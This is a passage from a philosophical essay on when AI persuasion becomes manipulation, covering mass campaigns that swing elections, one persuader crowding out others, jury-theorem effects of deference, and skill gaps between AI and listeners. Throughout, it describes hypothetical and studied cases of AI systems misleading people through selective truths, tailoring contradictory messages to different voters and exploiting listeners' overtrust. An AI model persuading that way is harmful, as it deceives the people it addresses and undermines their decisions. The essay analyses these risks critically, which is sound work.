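So a campaign can be very unlikely to change any particular person's vote and almost certain to change the result. This near-certainty depends on voters changing their minds independently of one another, but a news story on the eve of the vote could move everyone at once. It also depends on knowing the persuasion rate more precisely than any campaign does. The calculation assumes too that everyone listens, that changes of mind last until polling day, that nobody moves the other way and that the treaty's opponents run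 no campaign of their own. The race must also be close, because if the opponents led by 60% to 40%, the same 50,000 switches would leave them well ahead.

A human campaign could do the same in principle. At 20 conversations a day, reaching ten million people would take 10,000 volunteers fifty days each, or 500,000 canvasser-days. In the mass version, one system does this work with no more skill than a volunteer. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (May 2025) estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by traditional campaigning. At those rates, 50,000 switches would cost $2.4 million to $3.7 million instead of $5 million. The saving is modest because the estimate includes the cost of getting people to engage with a chatbot. For that reason, the paper judged the threat to democracy small at the time, though likely to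 grow with chatbot use. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the general point in its title.

Small effects of this kind do occur. In 2010, Facebook showed some 60 million American users a message about voting, which raised turnout among recipients by only 0.39 percentage points. But *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) estimates that the message produced about 340,000 extra votes in total, most of them cast by recipients' friends.

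### Parfit's torturers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) lists several mistakes in "moral mathematics", one of which is to treat a chance such as 1 in 101 as too small to matter morally. A nuclear engineer who ignores one-in-a-million risks will soon cause a catastrophe if he runs them across enough components and days.

Voting is another of Parfit's examples. Suppose a vote has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and the better candidate's victory would bring 200 million Americans an average net benefit of *b*. The expected benefit of the vote is then 200 million × *b* ÷ 100 million, or 2*b*. A voter who cares about other people therefore has reason to vote if *b* is more than half the burden of voting. This is a problem for Benn and Lazar's claim that little is at stake for a manipulated voter. Her vote has little effect on her own interests,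 but if she votes for the good of the country, someone who manipulates her vote may be interfering with something she has good reason to care about.

Effects can also be too small to notice. In Parfit's Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and although no single turn makes a perceptible difference, his victim ends the day in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and thinks it absurd to conclude that none of them acts wrongly.

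It is harder to say why each torturer acts wrongly. In 1984 Parfit thought it safer to appeal to what the torturers do together, because many people doubt that pain can become imperceptibly worse. He changed his mind in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft. If a torturer's nephew presses the button once when the machines are already half primed, Parfit finds it hard to believe that the nephew's act could be right if lightning had primed them and wrong if other torturers had. He now judged each act by the sum of its own effects on everyone.

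Philosophers still disagree about such cases. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, begins with an easy case, in which a factory owner poisons a stream and a girl in the village below dies. He argues that when the effects of many people's acts mingle, each act still has some chance of making a difference that matters. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) defends a similar position and calls the error of treating a tiny chance as no chance "rounding to zero". Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues instead that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, provided that its contribution is not superfluous. She has also pointed out, as *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) recounts, that someone may have good evidence of being far from any threshold, in which case the average effect of an act overstates the likely effect of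 their own. For example, a campaigner who knows the polls stand at 60 to 40 has such evidence.

### One agent, and effects that are not harms

Most of this debate is about how to hold one contributor responsible for something that many people do. The case against the mass campaign is simpler in this respect than the case against the Harmless Torturers, because one controller is behind every conversation. The controller cannot escape responsibility for the election result by saying that no single conversation was likely to change a vote, just as a torturer in the Bad Old Days could not excuse himself by saying that no single turn of the switch hurt.

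The comparison fails because the small effects are of different kinds. Each turn of the switch adds to someone's pain, but a listener who considers some true facts and changes her vote has not suffered even a tiny harm. Parfit also gives an example in which many small effects add up to a benefit. A thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, which carries it to a thousand wounded men in the desert, so each donor gives each man a thousandth of a pint. If the treaty would prevent a disaster, the conversations are more like the pints of water than the turns of the switch. Parfit's reasoning shows that small effects count, but not whether they count for or against the campaign.

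A critic might say that each listener does have a small complaint, perhaps because the campaign left out facts she would have liked to hear, and that ten million small complaints might amount to a large one. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* applies this idea to harm, suggesting in its abstract that someone who would inflict a tiny harm on each of very many people may in some cases be liable to be killed in their defence. Others doubt that small complaints add up. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, describes the common view that one should save a single life rather than spare any number of people a minor headache. On that view, ten million trifling complaints about omitted facts might never equal one serious complaint about manipulation. In any case, adding up the complaints would not turn the omissions into manipulation, just as repeating an acceptable conversation does not make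 it manipulative.

Parfit's draft also proposes that it makes no moral difference whether a given total of harm or benefit reaches people one by one or is spread thinly over all of them. He was not writing about persuasion, but the idea suggests a test. Suppose one minister decides whether to sign the treaty, and the volunteer wins her over with the honest script. All the influence that the mass campaign spread over an electorate now falls on one person, with the same result for the world. Few people would call this manipulation merely because so much depended on her decision. They might well ask whether she also heard from the other side and whether anyone could hold her to account, but those are questions about how a society makes decisions.

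### A best-seller and a national broadcast

Now suppose that the treaty's supporters put their case in a book. It contains the same selected facts and the same frightening story, ten million people read it, and 50,000 of them change their votes. The book has as much effect on the result as the mass campaign. Hardly anyone would say that it was fair advocacy when it had a thousand readers but became manipulative as its readership grew to ten million.

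The objection is more pressing for broadcasting, because its effects can be larger than those in the example. Economists use a "persuasion rate", the share of people reached by a message who change their behaviour because of it, leaving out those who would have acted that way anyway. In the election example, the rate needed for a tie is just under 1%. *Blameocracy* (2025), a paper on political rhetoric, notes that DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) found a rate above 9.45% for Fox News. If a large effect on a group were enough for manipulation, a sufficiently popular channel would be manipulating its viewers even if its programmes were truthful and fair.

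A book differs from the mass campaign in some ways that matter. Readers choose a book, often because other readers recommend it. Its text is the same for everyone, so a critic can buy a copy and answer it in public. The mass campaign adjusts each conversation in private. The New Republic's *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out* similarly contrasts a website's home page, where anyone can see a political message, with personalised feeds, which have no common version to compare them with. Benn and Lazar are also uneasy about adverts that present the same product differently to different people, since a person who knew about the other versions might resist.

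But the volunteer also adjusts her conversations in private, and nobody on the next street hears what she told the engineer. If private adjustment is manipulative, it is manipulative even on a single doorstep. Scale adds a separate problem, because outsiders can no longer find out what the public is hearing by talking to a few neighbours. The campaign could fix much of this problem by publishing its script and a large sample of its conversations. It would still reach ten million people and might still swing the vote, so if publication removes the objection, the objection was not only about the number of listeners.

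People have long treated a broadcaster's reach as morally important. The New Republic notes that American broadcasters historically accepted a duty to be evenhanded in return for licences to use the public airwaves. One might impose that duty on anybody with a powerful position in public debate without implying that one-sided speech tricks its listeners.

### What kind of wrong this could be

Benn and Lazar speak of manipulation because a group also has decision-making power, and someone might undermine it without undermining any individual member's. The shoppers who together help to create a monopoly are an example. It is harder to see how the honest campaign undermines the electorate's power to decide. If 50,000 people change their votes after considering relevant facts, the electorate may have decided better than it otherwise would have.

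The best argument that the electorate decided worse starts from voters' incentives. Each voter knows that her vote will probably not affect her own life, so she has little selfish reason to check the campaign's claims. The controller has strong reason to work on its message because it gains from the combined effect on all voters. A persuader who relies on this lack of scrutiny, and would drop half its facts if listeners checked them, does seem to exploit a weakness in collective decisions. Yet a volunteer who relied on it would exploit the same weakness in one listener, and a campaign that urged people to check its facts would not exploit it at all. "Stochastic manipulation" is therefore a good name for a practice that is already slightly manipulative towards individuals but mainly harms the group. The name does not fit an honest campaign merely because its audience is large.

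The arithmetic does support the claim about stakes, since a careless volunteer may lose the treaty's opponents one vote, while an equally careless system may lose them the election.

It also gives some support to the idea of a different wrong, whose victims need not have heard the campaign. The New Republic imagines Mark Zuckerberg deciding an election by showing a reminder to vote only to users who share his politics. The reminder does not harm the people who receive it. Those with the most cause for complaint never see it, so they cannot complain that they were manipulated. They object that one man has the power to choose the winner. The treaty's opponents could make the same objection to the mass campaign, with better reason than they could to a best-seller. An author who swings one vote can seldom count on swinging the next, but a controller who can tip close votes whenever it likes has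 power over them even when it does not intervene.

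## The argument from one persuader replacing many

A mass persuader could have other kinds of power besides power over close elections. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna worries about power over the arguments people have to choose from when they make up their minds. Someone could have that power without changing any election result.

### The marketplace of arguments

Hardly anyone can think of all the good arguments on a disputed question by themselves, so people rely on one another for them. Friends supply them in conversation, and the media, think tanks and universities do so in public life. Ideally, McKenna's "marketplace of arguments" offers a representative sample, with the central arguments on every side and the weaker ones in proportion.

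Human advocates have to devise an argument or rework an old one, then find somewhere to publish it. An AI system can produce a huge number of arguments within minutes, and McKenna thinks the quantity will often more than make up for any loss of quality. But only a handful of companies have the money, skills and infrastructure to build such systems. The worry is that these companies could dominate debate by crowding out other people's arguments, which they could not do if everyone had such systems or if the systems were slow.

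The argument about the marketplace does not depend on AI being more persuasive than people, because a system no better than a volunteer could still dominate a debate by sheer output. McKenna doubts that AI will ever persuade much better than people do, because people are wary of anyone who tries to change their minds. The fundraising experiments of June 2026, in which AI far outperformed professional canvassers, count against that doubt.

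The argument doesn't require listeners to be irrational either. Suppose someone hears a chatbot's good arguments for lower taxes, thinks them over and becomes less confident that the rich should pay more tax. McKenna sees nothing irrational in this, since the listener has responded to new evidence. The listener might understand the issue better after working it out alone, but few people can do that for most issues. Whether a friend would be a better guide than the chatbot depends on how well informed the friend is.

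*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that people will lose their warrant for beliefs they form through argument if highly persuasive AI arguments become common and the AI is far better at persuading than at telling the truth. McKenna considers a more favourable case, in which the arguments are genuine and their suppliers want people to accept the conclusions. Even then, McKenna sees a problem, because well-meaning owners could still decide which arguments the public hears.

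It is hard to say what a representative sample would be. The treaty's supporters might say that a debate full of arguments for the treaty reflects its merits, and its opponents would disagree. McKenna expects any rule for the fair use of persuasive AI to run into disputes like this. But a critic can object to domination without settling these disputes, by saying that no one should be able to set the balance of a public debate at will, even someone who would set it correctly.

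McKenna also considers an argument based on Mill, who thought that people who know only their own side of a case know little even of that side. One person's ignorance of the other side matters less if somebody else can explain it. If nobody in a society could, something would have gone badly wrong. McKenna is ambivalent about this argument, since it is unclear why people would stop constructing arguments just because a machine can do it for them.

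### Better voters and a worse majority

A separate reason for wanting many voices is that they may be more accurate together. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 concerns a vote between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

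If an odd number of voters *n* are each independently right with probability *p*, the chance that a majority is right is the sum of C(*n*, *h*) × *p*^*h* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *h*) over every *h* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*. Here *h* is the number of voters who are right, and C(*n*, *h*) is the number of ways to choose them. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, works through the case of three voters who are each right two times in three. Exactly two are right with probability 12/27 and all three with probability 8/27, so the majority is right with probability 20/27, or about 74%.

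If 101 voters are each independently right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If they all follow one adviser who is right 70% of the time, each voter improves by 15 percentage points, but the majority is now right only 70% of the time because it always matches the adviser. It is reasonable for each voter to follow a better judge, even though the group's decisions get worse when they all do.

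People seldom defer completely. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) describes a standard model in which each voter follows an opinion leader, here the adviser, with probability π and otherwise uses her own judgement. In this example, her chance of being right is 0.55 × (1 − π) when the adviser is wrong and 0.55 × (1 − π) + π when the adviser is right.

| Chance of following the adviser (π) | Each voter is right | Majority is right when the adviser is right | Majority is right when the adviser is wrong | Majority is right overall |
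|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.05 | 56% | 93% | 67% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 97% | 46% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 58% | over 99% | 11% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 60% | over 99% | 1% | 70% |
| 1 | 70% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

A little deference helps slightly, but more of it soon does harm because the voters can no longer outvote the adviser's mistakes. In a large group, this happens when 0.55 × (1 − π) falls below one half, or when π exceeds 1/11. Among ten million voters, the majority is almost certain to be right if they follow the adviser 9% of the time, but at 10% it is right only when the adviser is.

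This would be hard to notice from the voters themselves. Karge shows that if the leader and the voters are equally competent, the correlation between any two votes is π², or just 0.01 when π is 0.1. It is slightly lower in this example.

The figures for ten million voters do not describe any real electorate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes are correlated whenever they have common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of thinking, even if no voter influences another. It rejects as untenable the idea that huge groups are infallible. A fair comparison would therefore be with voters who already read the same newspapers. A mass persuader would do less damage to their independence, because they have less of it to lose.

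The objection from accuracy also depends on how good the adviser is. An adviser who was right 90% of the time would do better than the 101 independent voters, although McKenna's complaint about control would be just as strong. And the theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. The question of whether inspectors could detect a secret data centre has one, but the question of how much economic growth to give up for safety may not.

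Estlund shows that deference need not make votes dependent in the way that matters. Someone who agrees with the New York Times's editorials seven times out of ten may be good at spotting when the paper is wrong, or may be disagreeing at random. If the paper is right 70% of the time, disagreeing at random would make her right 58% of the time. Estlund calculates that voters who agree with the paper this often would have to be right at least 70% of the time for their votes to be independent. Voters who add enough judgement of their own can therefore follow a leader and still make a better majority.

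The treaty campaign is partly defensible because it gives people reasons to assess. But if the script omits a weakness in the inspection plan, ten million careful listeners may all miss it. Thousands of volunteers who chose their own facts would leave out different things, so their listeners' mistakes would be less alike. Volunteers who all read from the same script would not have this advantage, so the problem here is uniformity rather than the use of a machine.

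### One rule for every applicant

Creel and Hellman (2022) make a similar argument about hiring in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. They imagine a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. Her rule is arbitrary in that it serves her own aims badly. They argue that this arbitrariness alone does not wrong the applicants she rejects, because she has no duty to them to pursue her own interests efficiently. She would wrong them if she rejected them for their race or broke a promise about how she would choose, but not because her choice was arbitrary.

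Now suppose that one algorithm with an equally pointless rule replaces a thousand managers. It may then reject the same person for every job she applies for. Creel and Hellman call this systemic exclusion and argue that it needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule cannot provide. Even a rule that serves employers well may not be justified if it shuts someone out of enough opportunities. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) groups their idea with "outcome homogenization", another name for the same people losing out in many different decisions.

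This is a much better precedent for the scale argument than Parfit's torturers, because a decision that wrongs nobody on its own becomes objectionable when everybody makes it. It does not quite overturn the earlier point that repeating an acceptable conversation doesn't make any one of the conversations objectionable, because the rejected applicant meets the same rule repeatedly, while each listener hears from the mass campaign only once.

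A closer parallel would be a listener who gets the same selection of facts from her newspaper, her search engine and the assistant on her phone. When a volunteer leaves something out, somebody else will probably mention it, but nobody will if one persuader has replaced everybody else. The listener could then object to her situation even if no single conversation manipulated her, just as the applicant can object even though no single employer wronged her.

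How serious her objection is depends on what she is missing. Creel and Hellman focus on jobs and loans, and say that exclusion matters less in less important areas of life. They leave the full defence of their moral premise to others, but note that theories based on capabilities, autonomy or equality could each support it. Losing access to one side of a debate about a treaty surely harms a person less than being unable to find work, but it could matter a great deal to a society deciding whether to sign.

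Their remedy is to make decisions less uniform. If one model overlooks a qualified candidate and an equally good model overlooks a different one, an employer can choose between the models at random for each decision, so that neither candidate is always rejected. The treaty campaign could similarly use many scripts with different facts. Its listeners would then be less likely to share the same mistakes, which could answer the objection from accuracy. The objection from control would remain, because the controller would still decide what was in all the scripts.

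### Telling different people different things

Some kinds of variety make matters worse. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) imagine a virtual romantic partner that asks a user what she thought of a political debate, then casts doubt on one candidate in words tailored to her.

Different messages need not conflict. A parent who hears about children's futures and an engineer who hears about inspections may each be glad to learn what the other heard. But suppose the treaty lets inspectors enter data centres at short notice, and also lets governments refuse them on national security grounds. Without saying anything false, the campaign mentions only the right of entry to people who want strict enforcement, and only the right of refusal to people who distrust foreign inspectors.

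Suppose each group makes up 30% of voters and would oppose the treaty if it knew about both clauses, while the other 40% oppose it anyway. The campaign then wins 60% of the vote for a treaty that no voter would support if she knew what was in it. The two groups make opposite mistakes about the treaty, but the mistakes do not cancel out, because both lead to a vote in favor.

This is a serious wrong, but it doesn't require a large audience. A volunteer could do the same thing at two neighbouring doors, and each neighbour could complain that she had been misled. If the campaign's claims contradicted each other, it would also be telling at least one neighbour something false. Scale adds the ability to build a winning coalition of people who would abandon it if they learned what the others had been told. A campaign could check for this by asking whether its supporters in one group would still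 support the treaty after hearing what it told the other.

### Broadcasters, rivals and cheap advocacy

One reply is that newspapers and television channels already let a few owners address millions of people. This excuses AI persuaders only if the existing concentration is acceptable and AI adds little to it. McKenna could agree that the problem is familiar, since McKenna compared it to the worry that a few technology companies control much of what people see online. The second condition is doubtful. The Star's *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* (2025) reports a paper in *Nature* which found chatbots ten times as effective as television adverts and other traditional media at changing opinions of a candidate. This finding does not show how many people will talk to chatbots.

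Competition is a better reply. If the treaty's opponents have a system too, each side can supply facts the other leaves out. McKenna notes that a language model will argue for almost any position on request, within limits set in training, so both sides might use the same one. This works only if people hear from both systems and neither side is so much richer that it drowns out the other. If both sides use the same model, its developer also decides which arguments are unavailable to both.

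The jury example gives a rough idea of how much competition would be enough. Suppose the 101 voters divide as evenly as possible among several advisers, who are each right 70% of the time and err independently. With three advisers the majority is right about 78% of the time, with five about 84%, and with seven about 87%. So five independent advisers would do as well as 101 people thinking for themselves.

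Independence is the hard condition to meet. Rival companies may train their systems on the same data, and Creel and Hellman point out that such systems tend to make the same mistakes, so breaking up a monopoly may not be enough. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) likewise say in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that real AI advisers are rarely independent. When all the advisers agree, a user can't tell from their agreement whether they are right. If the seven advisers in the jury example always erred together, the majority would be right only 70% of the time, no more often than a single adviser.

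Even good advisers can be expected to disagree sometimes. If twenty independent advisers were each right 90% of the time, the majority would almost certainly be right, yet a user would see at least two advisers on each side about 61% of the time. Constant agreement among many systems on hard questions would therefore be a reason for suspicion. One controller can also fake a variety of voices. Burtell and Woodside warn that AI could cheaply imitate crowds of ordinary supporters, and people tend to conform to what they think others believe.

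Competition is more promising for a dispute like the one over the treaty, where each side has good reason to look for the other's omissions, than for a question on which every system omits the same consideration and no organised group has noticed.

The remaining reply is that cheap advocacy helps those who could never afford much of it. A tenants' association with no money for canvassers might be able to answer a property company for the first time. Burtell and Woodside give a reason why this may not happen. If anyone can buy persuasion from a commercial provider, money may be all a persuader needs, and the property company has more of it. Personal data and AI expertise would also favour large organisations.

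Lower prices could still help the association even if the company gained more from them. If people have attention to spare, the association's first messages may matter more to the debate than additional messages from a company that was already widely heard. But if attention is scarce and the company uses its savings to send a hundred times as many messages, people may never notice the association's.

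## The argument from a skill gap

Power over elections and public debate requires a large audience, but a skill gap can exist when a persuader talks to a single person, so the virtuoso version of the treaty campaign is the relevant one here. According to the skill-gap argument, people can accept one-sided advocacy from a volunteer because the listener is roughly her match, and a persuader far better than any human doesn't have this excuse.

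### One-sidedness among equals

Tarsney points out that people tolerate a good deal of mild deception, such as a lawyer professing confidence in a client's innocence, or a car maker advertising a safety award without mentioning that a rival's car won one from a more credible organisation. Tarsney thinks such behaviour does limited harm, partly because people expect it and allow for it, and partly because humans have roughly similar intellectual and communicative abilities, which limits how far they can exploit one another by subtle means. It is much easier to cheat someone out of her life savings with lies than with carefully selected truths, but a sufficiently skilled AI system might be able to do it with the truths.

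"Roughly similar" has to cover some large differences. Tarsney also observes that Plato could not persuade the Syracusans to adopt the political system of *The Republic*, and that Einstein could not persuade the world to give up nuclear weapons. If brilliance makes people so little more persuasive, we can tolerate one-sided advocacy despite ordinary differences in human talent. AI may fall outside that ordinary range, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI outdid expert persuaders as well as laypeople.

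Lawyers have a professional rule based on a different kind of parity. The North Carolina State Bar's *98 Formal Ethics Opinion 1* quotes a comment explaining that an advocate ordinarily presents only one side because the opposing party will present the other. When only one party appears before the judge, for example to request a temporary restraining order, nobody presents the other side, so the lawyer must disclose the facts the judge needs for an informed decision, including unfavourable ones.

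This rule concerns the balance between two advocates. A judge is a trained and sceptical listener, yet the rule does not rely on her to work out what a lone lawyer has left out. So whether one-sided advocacy is acceptable may depend at least as much on somebody answering it as on the listener's skill. The treaty volunteer also speaks with no opponent present, and few people would require her to list the treaty's flaws. But her listener can talk to other people before the vote, while a judge may have to rule at once on what one lawyer has told her.

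### Speech as force and as a drug

The idea that speech can overpower a listener is ancient. In the fifth century BC the Greek teacher of rhetoric Gorgias, in the *Encomium of Helen* (translated 1972), defended Helen of Troy against blame for leaving with Paris. He considers four explanations: the gods willed it, someone took her by force, someone persuaded her, or she fell in love. He argues that she is innocent on all four. If speech persuaded her, she was like a woman carried off by force, and only the persuader did wrong. He also compares the effect of speech on the soul to that of drugs on the body. Some drugs cure and others kill, and some speeches "drug and bewitch the soul with a kind of evil persuasion".

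Gorgias argues that speech would not have such power over people if they remembered the whole past, understood the present and foresaw the future. Because they can't, they rely on opinion, which is unreliable. Łapiński (2025), in *Dusza, ciało i potęga słowa w Pochwale Heleny Gorgiasza*, uses these limits on human knowledge to explain Gorgias's conception of rhetoric as an art that aims at persuasion and is indifferent to truth. On this account, the power of speech depends on how little the listener knows, so a persuader who knows far more than the listener should worry us more than one who merely speaks well.

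The comparison with force fails because a persuader, unlike an abductor, has to change the other person's mind, which gives the listener a chance to refuse. Gorgias seems to concede part of this in a passage whose Greek text is badly damaged: "persuasion has the form of necessity, but it does not have the same power". The comparison is also too broad. If being persuaded were like being abducted, the volunteer would wrong everyone she won over, and Gorgias would wrong everyone his speech persuaded. To use the comparison against the virtuoso persuader, someone would have to say at what point persuasion begins to resemble force, which Gorgias does not do.

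Drugs are a better comparison, since they can help or harm and their effect depends on the dose. But a drug works whether or not the patient understands it, while people can recover from a misleading argument by learning what was wrong with it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system. When a model without safeguards argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In a second conversation, an AI told these people that they had been misled in the first and rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. The comparison with drugs therefore fits best when a listener never hears the rebuttal.

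### An adult persuading a child

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, offer a more recent analogy. They are concerned about an AI system that pursues its own goals and is far more intelligent than people. They say superhuman persuasion is hard to imagine, but compare it to an intelligent adult convincing a child to do things that are not in the child's interest. They suggest that such an advantage could come from more knowledge, better reasoning, greater skill at psychological manipulation, or a willingness to ignore ethical limits.

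The last two would be objectionable between equals. The virtuoso persuader may not lie or threaten, and assuming that it uses manipulative skills would assume what the argument is meant to prove. Without them, the adult has only more knowledge and better reasoning, which a good teacher also has. Much of what is disturbing about the analogy comes from the adult's bad purpose.

Children also differ from adult listeners in ways largely unrelated to the size of the skill gap. They depend on adults, and young children may not yet understand that someone who wants something from them will choose what to tell them. A voter knows that a treaty campaign wants her support, and she can put off deciding or ask someone else. Adults are also supposed to make many decisions for children, but hardly anyone would want a campaign to do that for voters.

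Still, the analogy holds in one respect, since a child may not realise how badly outmatched she is. Bengio and colleagues add that people have some defences against manipulation by other people, but a superintelligent system might find strategies those defences don't stop, much as AI systems found ways of playing Go that the best human players had not foreseen. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes a short film in which a family wears AI glasses in a restaurant. The husband, wife and son each see a different server, which reads their faces and emotional cues to sell them more. Most diners can recognise a waiter who flatters them, but they have never had to guard against one who looks different to each person at the table.

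### When a good argument deserves little weight

A listener who realises that she is outmatched may be right to ignore an argument even if she can find nothing wrong with it. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defends this attitude in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted in 2019) with his experience of reading pseudohistory when young. Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* seemed obviously correct to him, and so did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other fringe authors, who were almost as convincing but contradicted one another. For example, Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit.

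At least some of these seemingly proven theories had to be false, so finding a theory convincing was a poor guide to whether it was true. In Bayesian terms, if false arguments are as convincing as true ones, the fact that an argument is convincing is not evidence that it is true. Alexander therefore decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe. If he heard a brilliant argument against them, he would agree that it made sense and keep his position.

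Let *t* be the chance that a persuader produces a case the listener finds compelling if the claim is true, and *f* the chance if it is false. If the listener starts with a credence of 0.5 in the claim, then by Bayes' rule her credence after hearing a compelling case should be *t* ÷ (*t* + *f*).

| Persuader | Compelling case if the claim is true (*t*) | Compelling case if it is false (*f*) | Credence after a compelling case | Credence after an unconvincing case |
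|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advocate | 60% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Highly skilled at arguing for anything | 95% | 90% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Highly skilled only when the claim is true | 95% | 20% | 0.83 | 0.06 |

A listener who believes the claim when the case is compelling and rejects it otherwise will be right 70% of the time with the ordinary advocate, but only 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance, with the persuader who can argue for anything. She would learn just as much from an unconvincing case by that persuader as from one by the ordinary advocate, but she will hear one only 7.5% of the time from the persuader, compared with 60% from the advocate.

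So skill can make an argument less informative without changing its words. The volunteer and the highly skilled machine might make exactly the same case for the treaty, but the listener should move to 0.75 if she hears it from the volunteer and barely move if she hears it from the machine. She will end up far too confident if she treats the machine as she would treat the volunteer. But adjusting correctly means giving little weight to a case that may be perfectly sound, so even an honest machine can't convince a sensible listener by arguing well.

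This calculation assumes she learns only that she found the case compelling. If she can check the facts, she learns those too. But a persuader with enough knowledge may be able to find four impressive truths in favour of almost any conclusion, so checking them doesn't tell her what a less selective search would have found.

Mathematical proof is different, which helps explain why an irresistible proof wrongs nobody. A reader who can follow every step will almost never find a proof of something false compelling. If *f* is one in a thousand and *t* is still 60%, a compelling proof should raise her confidence in the theorem from 0.5 to 0.998. She cannot resist the proof because it shows her that the theorem is true. A campaigner who would be just as hard to resist if he argued the other side has given her much less reason to believe him. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*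 says that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the hearer's rational scrutiny. That condition gives her little protection if the evidence for false claims nearly always withstands her scrutiny too.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports how often human and AI advisers changed people's minds. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. On the last question the adviser always argued against the participant's answer and was right about half the time, which fits a starting credence of 0.5 that the adviser is right. In the fourth experiment, human advisers changed participants' minds 65% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33% of the time when arguing for the wrong one. For OpenAI's GPT-5 the figures were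 78% and 63%. If a change of mind counts as a sign that the participant found the case compelling, then finding a case compelling should raise that credence to about 0.66 with a human adviser and 0.55 with GPT-5.

In the first experiment, an older model persuaded people 76% of the time when it argued for right answers and 82% when it argued for wrong ones, so being persuaded was no evidence that the model was right. Neither that gap nor the machine's smaller advantage from being right was statistically significant. The results illustrate what a loss of information would look like, but they don't establish that greater skill causes it.

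There is also some reason to expect truth to keep an advantage. Tarsney argues that leading someone towards what she would believe with all the relevant information is easier than leading her away from it, because a misleading speaker has to work against the evidence. A persuader that lies also has to keep its lies consistent.

Ignoring good arguments also has drawbacks. Alexander is glad that some people never learn to do it, even though they are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. In some circles, people refuse to consider that astrology doesn't work because the claim seems strange to them. If the treaty's supporters are right about an unfamiliar danger, a public that has learned to disregard clever arguments will disregard a true warning.

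All this suggests that a skill gap turns persuasion into manipulation when the persuader exploits a listener's mistake about how much its case proves. A listener who knows how little a compelling case from this persuader proves, and adjusts for it, hasn't been manipulated. The campaign could test for such exploitation by having its system tell some listeners at the outset that it could have made almost as good a case against the treaty. If the system persuades far fewer of them than of the other listeners, it was probably relying on the others to overestimate what its case proved. This fault lies within a single encounter, so even someone who thinks scale can never make persuasion manipulative could accept this account.

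### Doctors, lawyers and scientists

The obvious objection is that experts advise people with far less skill every day without manipulating them. A patient can't check a cardiologist's reasoning, just as a voter can't check a highly skilled persuader's. If a large skill gap were enough to make persuasion manipulative, nearly every medical consultation would be suspect.

The objection succeeds against the simple claim that a large gap is enough. But an expert's advantage is usually in her subject, and she may be no better than average at persuading. It also matters that she reports what she has found. Suppose a doctor's yes-or-no diagnoses are right nine times in ten, whichever answer she gives. If she says yes, a patient who was 50% confident that he had the disease can become 90% confident without understanding her explanation, because she would probably have said no if he didn't have it.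 The campaign's system would have argued for the treaty whatever the facts were, so the fact that it does so is no evidence for the treaty. For the same reason, a doctor's recommendation of a particular drug is no evidence for the drug if she is paid to recommend it.

Even a sincere expert can be wrong or careless, so society does not rely on sincerity alone. A doctor has a duty to the patient, who can usually get a second opinion and take time to decide, and can complain if things go wrong. Could an AI persuader meet the same conditions?

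The duty is the hardest to reproduce. A trial lawyer owes loyalty to the client and not to the jury, but the jury also hears from the other side. The campaign's system works for the campaign, and usually no opponent takes part in the conversation. The system could be held to the duty of a lawyer who appears alone before a judge and must volunteer the unfavourable facts, but it would then lose much of the one-sidedness that the argument is about. An assistant that works for the listener could more easily be held to a doctor's kind of loyalty, provided that its maker doesn't sell campaigns influence over what it tells her.

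The patient can get a second opinion from another doctor of similar ability. The voter's friends would be as outmatched as she is, so she may need one from another AI system. Tarsney proposes "defensive systems" that would flag misleading AI statements and add context to them, perhaps through a browser plug-in. These systems would have more information to use if the law required AI content to identify the model, the prompt and the unedited output. If misleading people is harder than informing them, a defensive system might cope with a persuader more capable than itself. But the listener needs its help before she acts, and Tarsney notes that one party could gain an advantage in an election by getting a cutting-edge system a few months before its rival. A compulsory system would also require strong assurances that its training was politically neutral.

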